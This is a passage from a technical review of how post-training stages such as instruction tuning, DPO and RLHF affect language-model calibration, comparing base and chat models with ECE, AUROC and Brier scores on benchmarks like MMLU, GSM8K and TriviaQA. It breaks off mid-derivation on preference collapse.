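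None of this shows what caused the sharpening. Dividing logits by a temperature above 1 reduces overconfidence whatever its source, and models without any preference tuning, such as image classifiers, can also be severely overconfident. A good fit to a base model also doesn't show that the chat model still contains a calibrated copy of that base model. DACA lowered GPT-4o's ECE on the medical questions from 0.21 to 0.07 using the base version of Gemma 3 (12B), a model from another company, and two other unrelated base models did nearly as well. For the method to work, the reference model's confidence only has to be about right on the questions where the models agree.

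A stricter test of pure sharpening is whether the same temperature works across datasets. If post-training had only divided a calibrated model's logits by a constant, multiplying them by that constant would restore calibration on every dataset. The RLHF models of 2022 came close to this, but chat models that reasoned before answering did not in a recent test. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, fitted temperatures to the answer tokens of Llama 3.1 (8B) on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on GSMHard, a harder variant. The GSM8K temperature lowered the ECE on GSMHard by 0.08, but the GSMHard temperature raised the ECE on GSM8K by 0.21.

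Raising the temperature also does little to reduce assertive wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that language models still favored emphatic phrases over hedges at the maximum temperature. This would follow from the pretraining account if hedges were rare in the model's distribution to begin with, but a reward for sounding sure could have made them just as rare.

### Why next-token training could calibrate whole answers

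The penalty on next-token predictions is a reason to expect calibrated probabilities for single-letter answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) extends this argument to the meaning of answers that can be worded in many ways. It groups all possible replies to a question into semantic classes, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together. The probability of a class is the total probability of its replies. The model's confidence is the probability of its most likely class, and its accuracy is how often that class is correct.

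Suppose a model gives its top class of replies 70% probability on each of a large group of questions, but that class is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every reply in the top class until the class totals 60% would reduce the average training penalty, just as it would with a single letter. The part of the penalty that depends on the class would fall from 0.696 to 0.673. This adjustment need not change the relative probabilities of the wordings within each class. Miscalibration therefore means that training did not make an available improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on its semantic classes exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss.

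A model writes one token at a time, however, so it has to make the adjustment token by token. Let $g_i$ be the probability that the reply will end up in the top class, given everything up to and including token $z_i$. To multiply the odds on the class by $e^t$, the model has to use

$$\tilde{p}(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \propto p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{t} - 1)\,g_i\bigr].$$

Lowering the probability of answering Paris from 70% to 60% multiplies its odds by 0.64. If the first token is "Paris", $g_1$ is 1 and the bracket is 0.64. If it is "Rome", $g_1$ is 0 and the bracket is 1. If it is "The", which reveals nothing about the city, $g_1$ is still 0.7 and the bracket is 0.75. After rescaling, "The" keeps its old probability, "Paris" loses some and "Rome" gains some. The correction is simple for any model that can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to answer Paris.

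Predicting its own most common answer is much harder for a model that reasons first. In long solutions to a maths problem, attempts diverge well before the result, and the model usually cannot tell at those steps which path leads to its most common answer. By the time it can tell, the reasoning has already determined the result. The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, but gives no reason to expect it after reasoning. Nor does it give a reason to expect calibration after RLHF or DPO, since neither minimizes the next-token penalty. Instruction tuning does minimize that penalty, so it need not break calibration. A comparison of checkpoints from one Mistral model is consistent with this.

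The equivalence between calibration and loss is fully proven, but the claim that pretraining leaves no easy improvement behind is a plausible assumption. The argument also applies only to questions that resemble the training text. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, because it consists of questions that people commonly get wrong.

### Base and chat models in three styles of answer

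To test the predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran base and chat models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered in a word or short phrase, in a full sentence, or with reasoning before the answer. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA (a set of difficult factual questions), GSM8K, and OpenMathInstruct, which consists mostly of competition-level maths. Every prompt contained five solved examples in the required style, and the chat models also received an instruction about the format.

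For every question they drew 50 samples at temperature 1, from base and chat models alike, which rules out the false gap described above. For maths answers in a word or with reasoning, a program extracted the result. For the other answers, another language model reduced each reply to a short answer, and on the factual questions it also grouped equivalent ones. The share of samples in the largest group was the confidence, which makes this a form of sampled confidence. They scored it with a smoothed version of ECE. Over 650 experiments gave this overall pattern:

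| Model | Word or phrase | Sentence | Reasoning first (maths only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Well calibrated | Well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Chat | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every experiment, including models with under a billion parameters, and calibration did not improve with size or accuracy. On the maths problems in these experiments, the same models were no longer well calibrated when they reasoned before answering.

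Base models that reason before answering are underconfident partly because the most common answer is the one scored. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem end in 18 and the other 20 are scattered over wrong numbers. The model's confidence in 18 is then 60%. If the most common answer is right on 95% of problems with this confidence, the model is underconfident by 35 percentage points, even though many of its individual attempts are wrong.

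Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from a GSM8K question alone. The models were well calibrated where the add-on succeeded and poorly calibrated where it failed. Nearly all the failures involved reasoning, so the correlation could reflect something else about reasoning. The smallest model provides better evidence for the mechanism, because it was also hard to predict when it answered in sentences without reasoning, and it was poorly calibrated there too.

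These results show that comparing a terse base model with a chat model that reasons can misrepresent the effect of post-training. On GSM8K, the base model would look calibrated and the chat model underconfident. Reasoning could account for this difference, because the base model also becomes underconfident when it reasons. On OpenMathInstruct, the same comparison would understate the effect of post-training. It would show a shift from calibrated to overconfident, but when both models reason, the shift is from underconfident to overconfident.

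When the style of answer is held constant, chat models are still more overconfident than base models if they answer in a word or a sentence. This is good evidence that reasoning before the answer isn't the whole explanation. It doesn't show that preference tuning is the cause, because the chat models had been through several kinds of training. In the November 2025 version of their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, while the abstract of the 2026 conference version refers more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures".

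### Token confidence after a chain of reasoning

Reasoning creates a different problem for token confidence. The probability that a model gives answer $a$ to question $x$ is an average over all the chains of reasoning $r$ it might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

Sampled confidence estimates the whole sum, while the probability of the answer tokens at the end of one chain is only $P(a \mid x, r)$ for that chain. Suppose 60% of a model's chains reach the correct answer, 18, and the rest reach other numbers, and the model always gives the chain's conclusion a probability of 0.99. Its sampled confidence in 18 is 0.60, but its token confidence in each chain's conclusion is 0.99, even when that conclusion is wrong. Comparing that 0.99 with the letter probability of a base model that answered at once would violate premise 3, although both numbers are token probabilities.

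Ma and colleagues found this kind of saturation in practice. They tested five chat models, some trained specifically to reason, on three sets of maths problems. Qwen3 (8B) answered 95.8% of GSM8K problems correctly, with an ECE of 0.042 on its answer tokens. On GSMHard it answered 81.0% correctly, with an ECE of 0.190. In both cases the ECE equals the error rate, as it would if the model's confidence were always 1.

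Averaging the token probabilities over the whole response, including the reasoning, gave a lower ECE for every model on every dataset. For Qwen3 (8B), the ECE was 0.006 on GSM8K and 0.144 on GSMHard. Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement to small differences that build up over the response, with average probability tending to rise in correct responses and fall in incorrect ones. They may be right, but the low ECE on GSM8K is also partly luck. An ECE of 0.006 means that average confidence was within 0.6 percentage points of the 95.8% accuracy. On GSMHard, accuracy was 81.0%, so an average confidence of about 95% would produce the ECE of 0.144. Confidence seems to have stayed nearly the same while accuracy fell by 15 points, so it matched accuracy on GSM8K because accuracy there happened to be about 95%.

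Other researchers have measured confidence at a different point or used a different quantity. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) measures the option probabilities of reasoning models after 95% of the chain on two of its datasets, because the final probabilities are so saturated. It measures those of other models at the answer itself. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) defines token confidence by how peaked the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens are, rather than by the probability of the token the model wrote. Such measures can help to identify good answers, but a difference in either between a base and a chat model could come from the measuring rule.

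Response length can also confound the comparison. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning models often think for too long and that their shorter chains are more often correct. If shorter chains also have higher average token probabilities, an average over the whole response could identify correct answers just by tracking length. A chat model trained to reason may write far longer chains than its base model, so the average would cover very different text in each. Ma and colleagues tested no base models, so their results cannot show how much this affects comparisons between base and chat models. Giving both models the same written reasoning would remove the difference in length, but the probability of the answer would then measure how readily each model accepts a given argument, rather than its confidence in an answer it worked out itself.

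## How accuracy and the choice of score affect the result

Even with matched prompts and settings, a chat model may be more or less accurate than its base model, and ECE depends on both accuracy and confidence. The result also depends on how strictly researchers grade the answers and which score they compute.

### Better answers with unchanged confidence

Suppose a base model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 54 of them are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.5, and 20 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Post-training then teaches it the answers to 16 of the 20 questions it got wrong at the lower confidence and changes nothing else.

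| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 90% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.154 | 0.154 |

The ECE rises to 0.16 because the model is now underconfident. If post-training had instead made it forget 16 of the 20 answers it got right at 0.5 confidence, the ECE would also have been 0.16, but the model would have been overconfident. That overconfidence would be real, but it would come from lost knowledge, not from a reward for sounding sure.

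The signed gap, which is average confidence $\bar c$ minus accuracy $a$, keeps the two causes apart:

$$\Delta(\bar c - a) = \Delta \bar c - \Delta a.$$

ECE is always at least as large as the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. The two are equal when the model is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin. If a model remains overconfident in every bin and its average confidence doesn't change, each one-point change in accuracy moves its ECE by one point in the opposite direction.

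How much this matters depends on whether confidence follows accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across the tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, as one would expect if their base models were less confident on the tasks they did badly. But in Kim and Kang's experiments, token confidence depended largely on the prompt and was much higher after the full prompt than after the bare question. The full prompt gave the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 combinations of model and dataset where accuracy was above 50%, and in none where accuracy was below 50%.

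### Stricter marking

Even with the same models, accuracy also depends on the rule for matching answers to references. Kim and Kang usually accept an answer if it equals a reference answer or if either string contains the other. If the reference is "hyponatraemia", the answer "acute hyponatraemia" passes under this rule but fails under exact match. Switching to exact match lowered average accuracy from 49% to 39% across 15 combinations. Kim and Kang left out TruthfulQA, where hardly any answers matched exactly.

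The stricter rule changed the difference between the ECE of stated confidence and the ECE of token confidence by 0.181 on average when token confidence was measured after the bare question, but by only 0.005 when it was measured after the full prompt. After the bare question, token confidence was below accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations, and stated confidence was above it in all 15. The stricter rule lowered accuracy, bringing it closer to token confidence and further from stated confidence, so the two ECEs moved in opposite directions. After the full prompt, both kinds of confidence were above accuracy, so both ECEs rose by similar amounts.

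The same arithmetic applies to a base model and its chat version. Suppose both are right on 50% of questions, and the base model gives every answer 40% confidence while the chat model gives every answer 70%. Their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.20. If a stricter grading rule lowers both accuracies to 40%, the ECEs become 0 and 0.30. The difference between the models triples, and the base model looks perfectly calibrated. Exact match could also mark more of the chat model's right answers wrong than the base model's, because chat models often add words around the answer. Grading multiple-choice answers by letter avoids both problems.

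The method of estimating ECE mattered much less. Kim and Kang replaced their ten bins with three estimators that need no fixed bins. The difference between the two signals changed by 0.004 to 0.027 on average, depending on the estimator and the prompt, and by at most 0.092 in any one combination. They also tried between 5 and 50 bins, and the number of combinations in which the choice of prompt reversed the result stayed at eight. These tests compared signals within chat models, but they suggest that a large gap between base and chat models is unlikely to come from the bins.

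### What AUROC and the Brier score add

AUROC uses only the order of the confidences, so it cannot show whether they are too high. Kim and Kang still recommend reporting it beside ECE because, they argue, ECE depends on accuracy and AUROC does not. This is true in the limited sense that AUROC stays the same if right answers become more common while the spread of confidence among right answers, and among wrong ones, does not change. In the example with 100 questions, AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.50 because post-training corrected mainly low-confidence errors. Six of the ten remaining errors have a confidence of 0.9, the same proportion as among the right answers.

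The selection of questions can also change AUROC. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), GPT-4o had an accuracy of 85% and an AUROC of 0.85 on 5,000 trivia questions. On a subset of 336, which the researchers sampled evenly across levels of confidence, its accuracy was 63% and its AUROC was 0.78. A base model tested on one set and a chat model tested on the other could differ this much because of the questions alone.

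Stated percentages bring a further difficulty because models use few distinct values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3 (32B) stated only eight different values on a set of film reviews and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. They scored several kinds of confidence by progressively discarding the least confident answers and measuring the accuracy of the rest. When they joined the resulting points with straight lines, sampled confidence, based on four samples per question, ranked first of five methods with a score of 0.81. When they used steps instead, which assume no improvement between available thresholds, it ranked last with 0.68. Token probabilities scored 0.72 either way. Measures of this kind can therefore favour the model with fewer distinct confidence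 values, unless the researcher uses steps.

The Brier score combines calibration, ranking and accuracy. If all the answers in a bin $B_m$ have the same confidence, the score splits into

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - a\bigr)^2}_{\text{separation}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{accuracy}}.$$

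The separation term is large when accuracy differs a lot between bins, that is, when confidence distinguishes the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. In the example, the score is 0 − 0.038 + 0.192 = 0.154 before post-training and 0.064 − 0 + 0.090 = 0.154 afterwards. The model has lost both its calibration and its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, but the rise in accuracy exactly offsets both losses in the score.

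Kadavath and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a model on trivia to predict which questions it could answer. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic and 0.62 on GSM8K, but their Brier scores were nearly equal, at 0.194 and 0.200. Kadavath and colleagues describe the GSM8K Brier score as somewhat misleading, because the overwhelming majority of the questions were ones that the model got wrong and had given low confidence.

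For the chat version of Llama 3.1 (8B) on MMLU, the Brier score understates the change in confidence. The model's accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, which lowered the score's accuracy term by about 0.02. The Brier score still rose by about 0.03, so calibration and separation together must have worsened by about 0.05.

### Chosen answers and all options

Suppose a model gives 0.97 to its chosen letter and 0.01 to each of the other three, and it is right 70% of the time. Scored on its choices, it has an ECE of 0.97 − 0.70 = 0.27. Scored over all four letters, a quarter of the probabilities are 0.97 and have that same gap of 0.27. The other three quarters are 0.01. Those letters are right 10% of the time, because they share the remaining 30% of right answers, so their gap is 0.09. The ECE is then

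$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.27) + \tfrac{3}{4}(0.09) = 0.135,$$

which is half as large for the same model and the same answers. If there were ten options and the model gave the nine others equal shares of the remaining 0.03, the ECE over all options would be 0.054.

The GPT-4 plots used all four letters. If GPT-4's errors had the simple shape of this example, its ECE of 0.074 after post-training would correspond to about 0.15 on only the letters it chose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open chat models on MMLU and found ECEs between 0.11 and 0.42, apparently on chosen letters. GPT-4 looks better calibrated than all six if its ECE is not converted, but the converted figure falls within their range.

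The calibration charts in Kadavath et al. include every answer option, but their ECE includes only the most probable one, so a chart and an ECE for the same test can describe different sets of predictions. He et al. scored the most probable letter, as did *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). That paper reports that GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability. Those percentages describe one group of very confident answers to medical licensing questions, so they do not conflict with the poorer calibration in OpenAI's plot.

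When a paper does not specify whether its ECE covers all options or only the chosen answers, readers can sometimes infer this from the size of the ECE. If exactly one of $k$ options is correct and their probabilities add up to one, the average probability and the share of correct options are both $1/k$, so the ECE over all options cannot exceed $2/k$. An ECE above 0.5 with four options, or above 0.2 with ten, must therefore have been computed over the chosen answers only.

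### Model pairs whose ECE fell

Some early results went against the usual pattern. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared base and chat versions of the open models of the time on five multiple-choice benchmarks. When they took confidence from the full text of each option, ECE fell after post-training for some pairs. These included OLMo (7B) and Qwen (72B) on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, and Llama 3 (8B) on the humanities questions of MMLU.

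They then used static calibration error (SCE), which treats each option position as a separate class. For option A, it compares the probability the model gives A on every question with how often A is right, whether or not the model chose it. It does the same for the other options and averages the errors. SCE can detect errors that cancel out in ECE. For example, if a model is 10 points overconfident when it chooses A and 10 points underconfident when it chooses B, the two errors can cancel out in ECE when both sets of answers fall in the same bin.

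For the pairs whose ECE had fallen, SCE rose or barely changed. When Oh and Hwang took confidence from option letters instead of the options' full text, SCE rose for every model on every task. But when they used the lowest-scoring token in each option's text, SCE fell by 1% to 6% for Llama 3 (8B) and Mistral (7B) on two of the benchmarks.

They regard SCE on option letters as the stricter test and conclude that post-training consistently harms calibration, which later studies also found for letter probabilities. But they reached that combination after other combinations had given mixed results, and a uniform result doesn't show that a score is the right one. They also report changes as percentages of the base model's error, so the same absolute increase looks larger when that error is small. Their mixed results suggest that the sign of a small change can depend on the score.

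### Accuracy cannot explain the larger gaps

Hu and colleagues found much larger changes in 2025. They tested pairs of base and chat models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, before averaging the models' weights. Their evaluations used five solved examples, while the MMLU comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used none.

| Model pair | Accuracy, base → chat | ECE, base → chat |
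|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 11.2% → 14.2% | 0.07 → 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 27.9% → 29.8% | 0.02 → 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 42.4% → 39.8% | 0.02 → 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 49.4% → 47.8% | 0.04 → 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 28.7% → 28.1% | 0.06 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 32.1% → 32.8% | 0.04 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 43.6% → 43.1% | 0.06 → 0.45 |

Accuracy changed by at most 3 points, while ECE rose by at least 0.27. The chat models' ECEs are all above 0.2, the highest value possible when ECE is averaged over all ten options, so they must have been calculated from the chosen answers only.

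Gemma 3 (12B) lost 2.6 points of accuracy. If post-training had turned that many right answers wrong and left all confidences unchanged, the ECE could have risen by at most 0.026, but it rose by 0.51. ECE could also rise with confidences and overall accuracy unchanged if right answers moved from confident predictions to doubtful ones. But Hu and colleagues found that average confidence on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from around 40% to over 90% after post-training. The accuracy of Gemma 3 (12B) on those questions fell by only one point.

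On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the same model's accuracy rose from 54% to 63%. Its ECE also rose, from 0.02 to 0.33, even though higher accuracy should have reduced any overconfidence. He et al. saw a related pattern in older models, where the accuracy difference between base and chat versions shrank or even reversed as model size increased, but the difference in ECE remained large.

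Accuracy explains much of the variation between tests for a single chat model. Average confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum when no bin is underconfident. For the chat version of Gemma 3 (12B), the sum is 0.96 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.93 on both GPQA and MMLU-Pro, although accuracy ranges from 34% to 63%. Its ECE is nearly twice as high on GPQA as on BIG-Bench Hard, apparently because the questions are harder but its confidence hardly drops. The base version's average confidence was within 5 points of its accuracy on all three tests.

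### What a comparison should report

Researchers should report each model's accuracy and average confidence on its chosen answers. These show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, and whether accuracy, confidence or both changed. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy over all options doesn't show this when the options' probabilities add up to one, because it is then always zero. Researchers should also report AUROC or another ranking measure, the rule for marking answers, and whether the ECE covers chosen answers or all options.

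The difference in scores between two models needs its own confidence interval. Kim and Kang used a paired bootstrap to compare signals, and the method also works for comparing models. The researcher draws a new sample of questions from the test set with replacement, keeps both models' answers to each question together, and recomputes the difference in scores. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Pairing matters because a sample with many hard questions affects both models, and much of that shared variation cancels in the difference.

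A comparison should also use the same questions for both models, with the same rule for unreadable answers. It should report results separately for the questions on which both models gave the same answer. Accuracy on these questions is identical, so any difference in the signed gap comes entirely from average confidence. These questions tend to be easier than the rest, so results on them cannot replace those for the full test. In the example with 100 questions, the two versions would agree on 84 questions and have the same confidence on each, so the comparison would correctly show that post-training had not changed confidence, even though the ECE for the full set rose by 0.16.

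## What changes between a base model and its chat version

Suppose a researcher measures the same signal in a base model and its chat version, using the same questions and prompts, and finds that the chat version is much more confident but about equally accurate. Something in the later training must be responsible. Premise 4 is narrower than this conclusion because it requires preference tuning to be the only training that separates the two models. That is rarely true of the pairs developers release, and studies that examine the stages of post-training separately disagree about which one harms calibration.

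### What a released pair can differ in

Up to five steps can shape the difference between the two models:

| Step | What the developer does | How it could change confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining on instruction-like text | Adds questions with answers and solved problems to the end of pretraining | Makes the base model itself more like a chat model |
| Instruction tuning | Trains on example answers, often in several passes | Raises the probability of one kind of answer |
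| Preference tuning | Rewards preferred answers, or trains on ranked pairs | Concentrates probability on the preferred answer |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Rewards answers that a program marks as right | Concentrates probability on the answer most likely to be right |
| Merging checkpoints | Averages the weights of several versions | Can undo part of an earlier change |

Late pretraining matters because a model that has seen many questions with answers still counts as a base model if it was trained only to predict the next token. The two Qwen base models that Kim and Kang tested came with a chat template and followed the answer format far more often than the others. This is consistent with pretraining on conversations, but the evidence is circumstantial. If the Qwen2.5 base models did see such text, it seems to have done little harm to their calibration on MMLU-Pro, where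 Hu and colleagues measured ECEs between 0.04 and 0.06. It would still complicate the pretraining account, since some of the text these models imitate might be assistants' replies rather than ordinary human writing.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can cause overconfidence even though nobody's preferences enter into it. Take a group of questions that a model cannot tell apart, where "B" is right 70% of the time and "C" the rest, and suppose the model starts with calibrated probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If it answers in those proportions, it earns the reward on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the questions. If it always answers "B", it earns the reward on 70%. Under the RLHF objective, with a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1, the best model multiplies the odds on "B" by

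$$e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.1} = e^{4} \approx 55,$$

which takes them from 7:3 to about 127:1. Confidence in "B" is now 99%, and "B" is still right on 70% of the questions.

The developers of the leading closed models don't release base versions, so outside researchers can't run the comparison on them. OpenAI could plot the calibration of both versions of GPT-4 because it had both. The studies that separate the stages all use small open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

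### Instruction tuning without any preference tuning

The most direct test of premise 4 is to tune a base model on example answers, stop there, and see whether calibration has changed. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, did this with three base models and two collections of instructions, OpenHermes and the Tulu 3 mixture. They tested the results on GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. For confidence they took the perplexity of each option, a measure of how improbable the model finds the text, and converted the four values into probabilities that add up to one. They also repeated each run with label smoothing, a change to the training target. These are the average ECEs:

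| Base model | Before tuning | OpenHermes | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tulu 3 | Tulu 3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

In all six runs without smoothing, calibration got worse and accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points. Calibration can therefore get worse without preference tuning. But the size of the loss varied widely. Training on the same OpenHermes data raised ECE by 27 points for the small Gemma model and by about one point for the Mistral model.

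The same study includes an exception on MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages with up to ten options. Mistral's ECE fell slightly after tuning, from 0.150 to 0.132 with OpenHermes and 0.129 with Tulu 3. Its accuracy rose by 4 and 7 points in those runs. Gains of that size could lower the ECE by themselves if the model was overconfident before tuning.

In Yoruba, a language absent from the tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy did not change. The tuning can hardly have taught the model anything about exam questions in Yoruba, so it seems to have raised confidence in general.

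Further next-token prediction can damage the calibration that next-token prediction produced, partly because the penalty favours calibration only on the text the developer trains on, and exam questions in 42 languages are not that text. Repeated passes over the same examples may also contribute. Suppose again that the model cannot tell a group of prompts apart, and that "B" is the example answer in 70% of them. On the first pass, giving "B" a probability of 0.7 minimizes the penalty. By the third pass the model may recognise individual prompts, and then the penalty is smallest when the answer it saw last time gets a probability near 1. If that near-certainty carries over to new questions, the model becomes more confident without knowing more. In pretraining, by contrast, most of the text is new to the model.

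Label smoothing prevents this. The developer sets the target probability for the example token slightly above 0.9 instead of at 1, and spreads the other tenth evenly over the whole vocabulary. The penalty is then smallest at that target, so pushing the probability higher increases it. In the table, smoothing removed most of the damage to calibration in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and accuracy on GlobalMMLU changed by at most 0.3 points. The method is imprecise because the 0.9 isn't based on how often the model is right.

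*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* has older evidence about repeating the tuning data. The researchers tuned LLaMA (7B) for three passes on equal amounts of data from either Alpaca, which consists of answers written by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They measured calibration on ordinary text, on the first token of names in Wikipedia passages, and on MMLU with five solved examples. Calibration got worse during training in almost every run, and full fine-tuning on Alpaca worsened it the most. On MMLU, the model tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass, but its calibration worsened quickly over the next two.

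The researchers think Alpaca did more harm because it is less varied. It was built from only 175 seed tasks, and its answers are more similar to one another in meaning. They also tried LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, extra training passes often changed the ECE by only about 0.001.

Synthetic answers also make it harder to tell which kind of tuning caused a model's overconfidence. Suppose preference tuning has pushed a model's probability of "B" from 0.70 to 0.95, and a developer then instruction-tunes a second model on answers sampled from the first. About 95% of those answers will be "B", so the second model minimizes its penalty by also giving "B" a probability of 0.95. Its overconfidence comes from the first model's preference tuning, even though it has only had instruction tuning itself. Tuning on answers that people wrote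 avoids this problem, which is a reason to take the OpenAssistant runs seriously despite their age.

### What the later stages add

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* then applied RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The ECE did not rise significantly, and further passes did not make it worse. This result is the usual source for the claim that instruction tuning causes the miscalibration and RLHF does little harm.

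The experiment does not fully support that claim. The researchers ran PPO with LoRA, which had limited the damage in their own instruction-tuning runs, so LoRA rather than RLHF may explain why the damage was small. They also started from the checkpoint that full fine-tuning on Alpaca had already damaged most. And GPT-4 had ranked the answers used to train the reward model, so any human preference for confident replies could influence the training only indirectly.

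Nakkiran and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one with instruction tuning followed by DPO. They again measured confidence as agreement among samples. When the models answered in full sentences, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, but the comparison covers only one lineage, and the results of Huang and colleagues show how much instruction tuning can vary between models.

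OLMo 2 (7B) allows a finer comparison because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage: instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Tan and colleagues measured three kinds of confidence at each checkpoint on TriviaQA. The third, semantic entropy, comes from sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and computing how widely they spread over the groups. The ECEs were:

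| Confidence signal | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that all these post-training methods impair calibration. That is right for token confidence, and the first stage, instruction tuning, seems to have caused most of the impairment. The OLMo 2 base model had an ECE of 0.027 when it scored the final chat model's answers. If that is a fair baseline, instruction tuning accounts for roughly three quarters of the total rise in ECE, DPO for a bit less than a fifth, and the last stage for about a tenth.

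The other two rows show the opposite change. DPO and reinforcement learning each lowered the ECE of stated confidence and of semantic entropy, in the same model and on the same questions. Someone who looked only at stated confidence would conclude that preference tuning improves calibration.

### Do the signals explain the disagreement?

Differences in how the studies measured confidence probably explain part of their disagreement about which training stage harms calibration. The LLaMA and OLMo 2 experiments used token probabilities and attributed most of the loss to instruction tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues used agreement in meaning and attributed it to DPO. These findings could all be true of a single model. Instruction tuning gives a model a fairly uniform style, which raises the probability of each token in a typical reply but need not change how often the model answers Paris or Rome.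 In that case, average token probability would rise and agreement in meaning would stay the same.

A more uniform style can't be the whole explanation. It can raise confidence much less in multiple-choice tests, where the options are fixed, but instruction tuning still damaged calibration on these tests in both the LLaMA experiments and those of Huang and colleagues.

DPO lowered the ECE of semantic entropy in OLMo 2 from 0.258 to 0.197, although it damaged agreement among samples in Mistral. Both measures come from sampling, so the choice of signal would not fully explain the different results. But the two measures are not interchangeable, because an entropy rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 is not a probability of being right. If ten samples split evenly between two meanings, for example, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, and the largest value possible for ten samples is ln 10, or 2.30. Dividing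 the first by the second and subtracting the result from 1 gives a "confidence" of 0.70, although neither answer has more than half the samples. An ECE computed from such numbers can fall for reasons that have little to do with calibration.

The results for stated confidence may have a more mundane explanation. The model has to follow an instruction to produce a usable number, and Tan and colleagues attribute this signal's erratic results to its dependence on instruction following. Later stages of training presumably improve that skill. Higher accuracy at the later checkpoints would also have helped.

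Apart from the training signals, the studies all differ in their training recipes, including the data, the number of passes, the choice of full fine-tuning or LoRA, and how strongly the developer optimized for preferences. A light PPO run on one model and a heavier DPO run on another don't really test the same thing, so asking which stage harms calibration in general may be the wrong question.

### Preference collapse

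*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* offers a specific mechanism by which preference tuning could do harm. Let $y_w$ be the answer that people preferred to a prompt $x$, and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Preference collapse means that the tuned model $\pi$ favours $y_w$ more strongly than people do:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x).$$

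The right-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$.

It is easy to see why this happens with DPO. Call that probability $p$, and let $\pi_0$ be the model before tuning. If DPO fits the preferences perfectly, the tuned model's odds are

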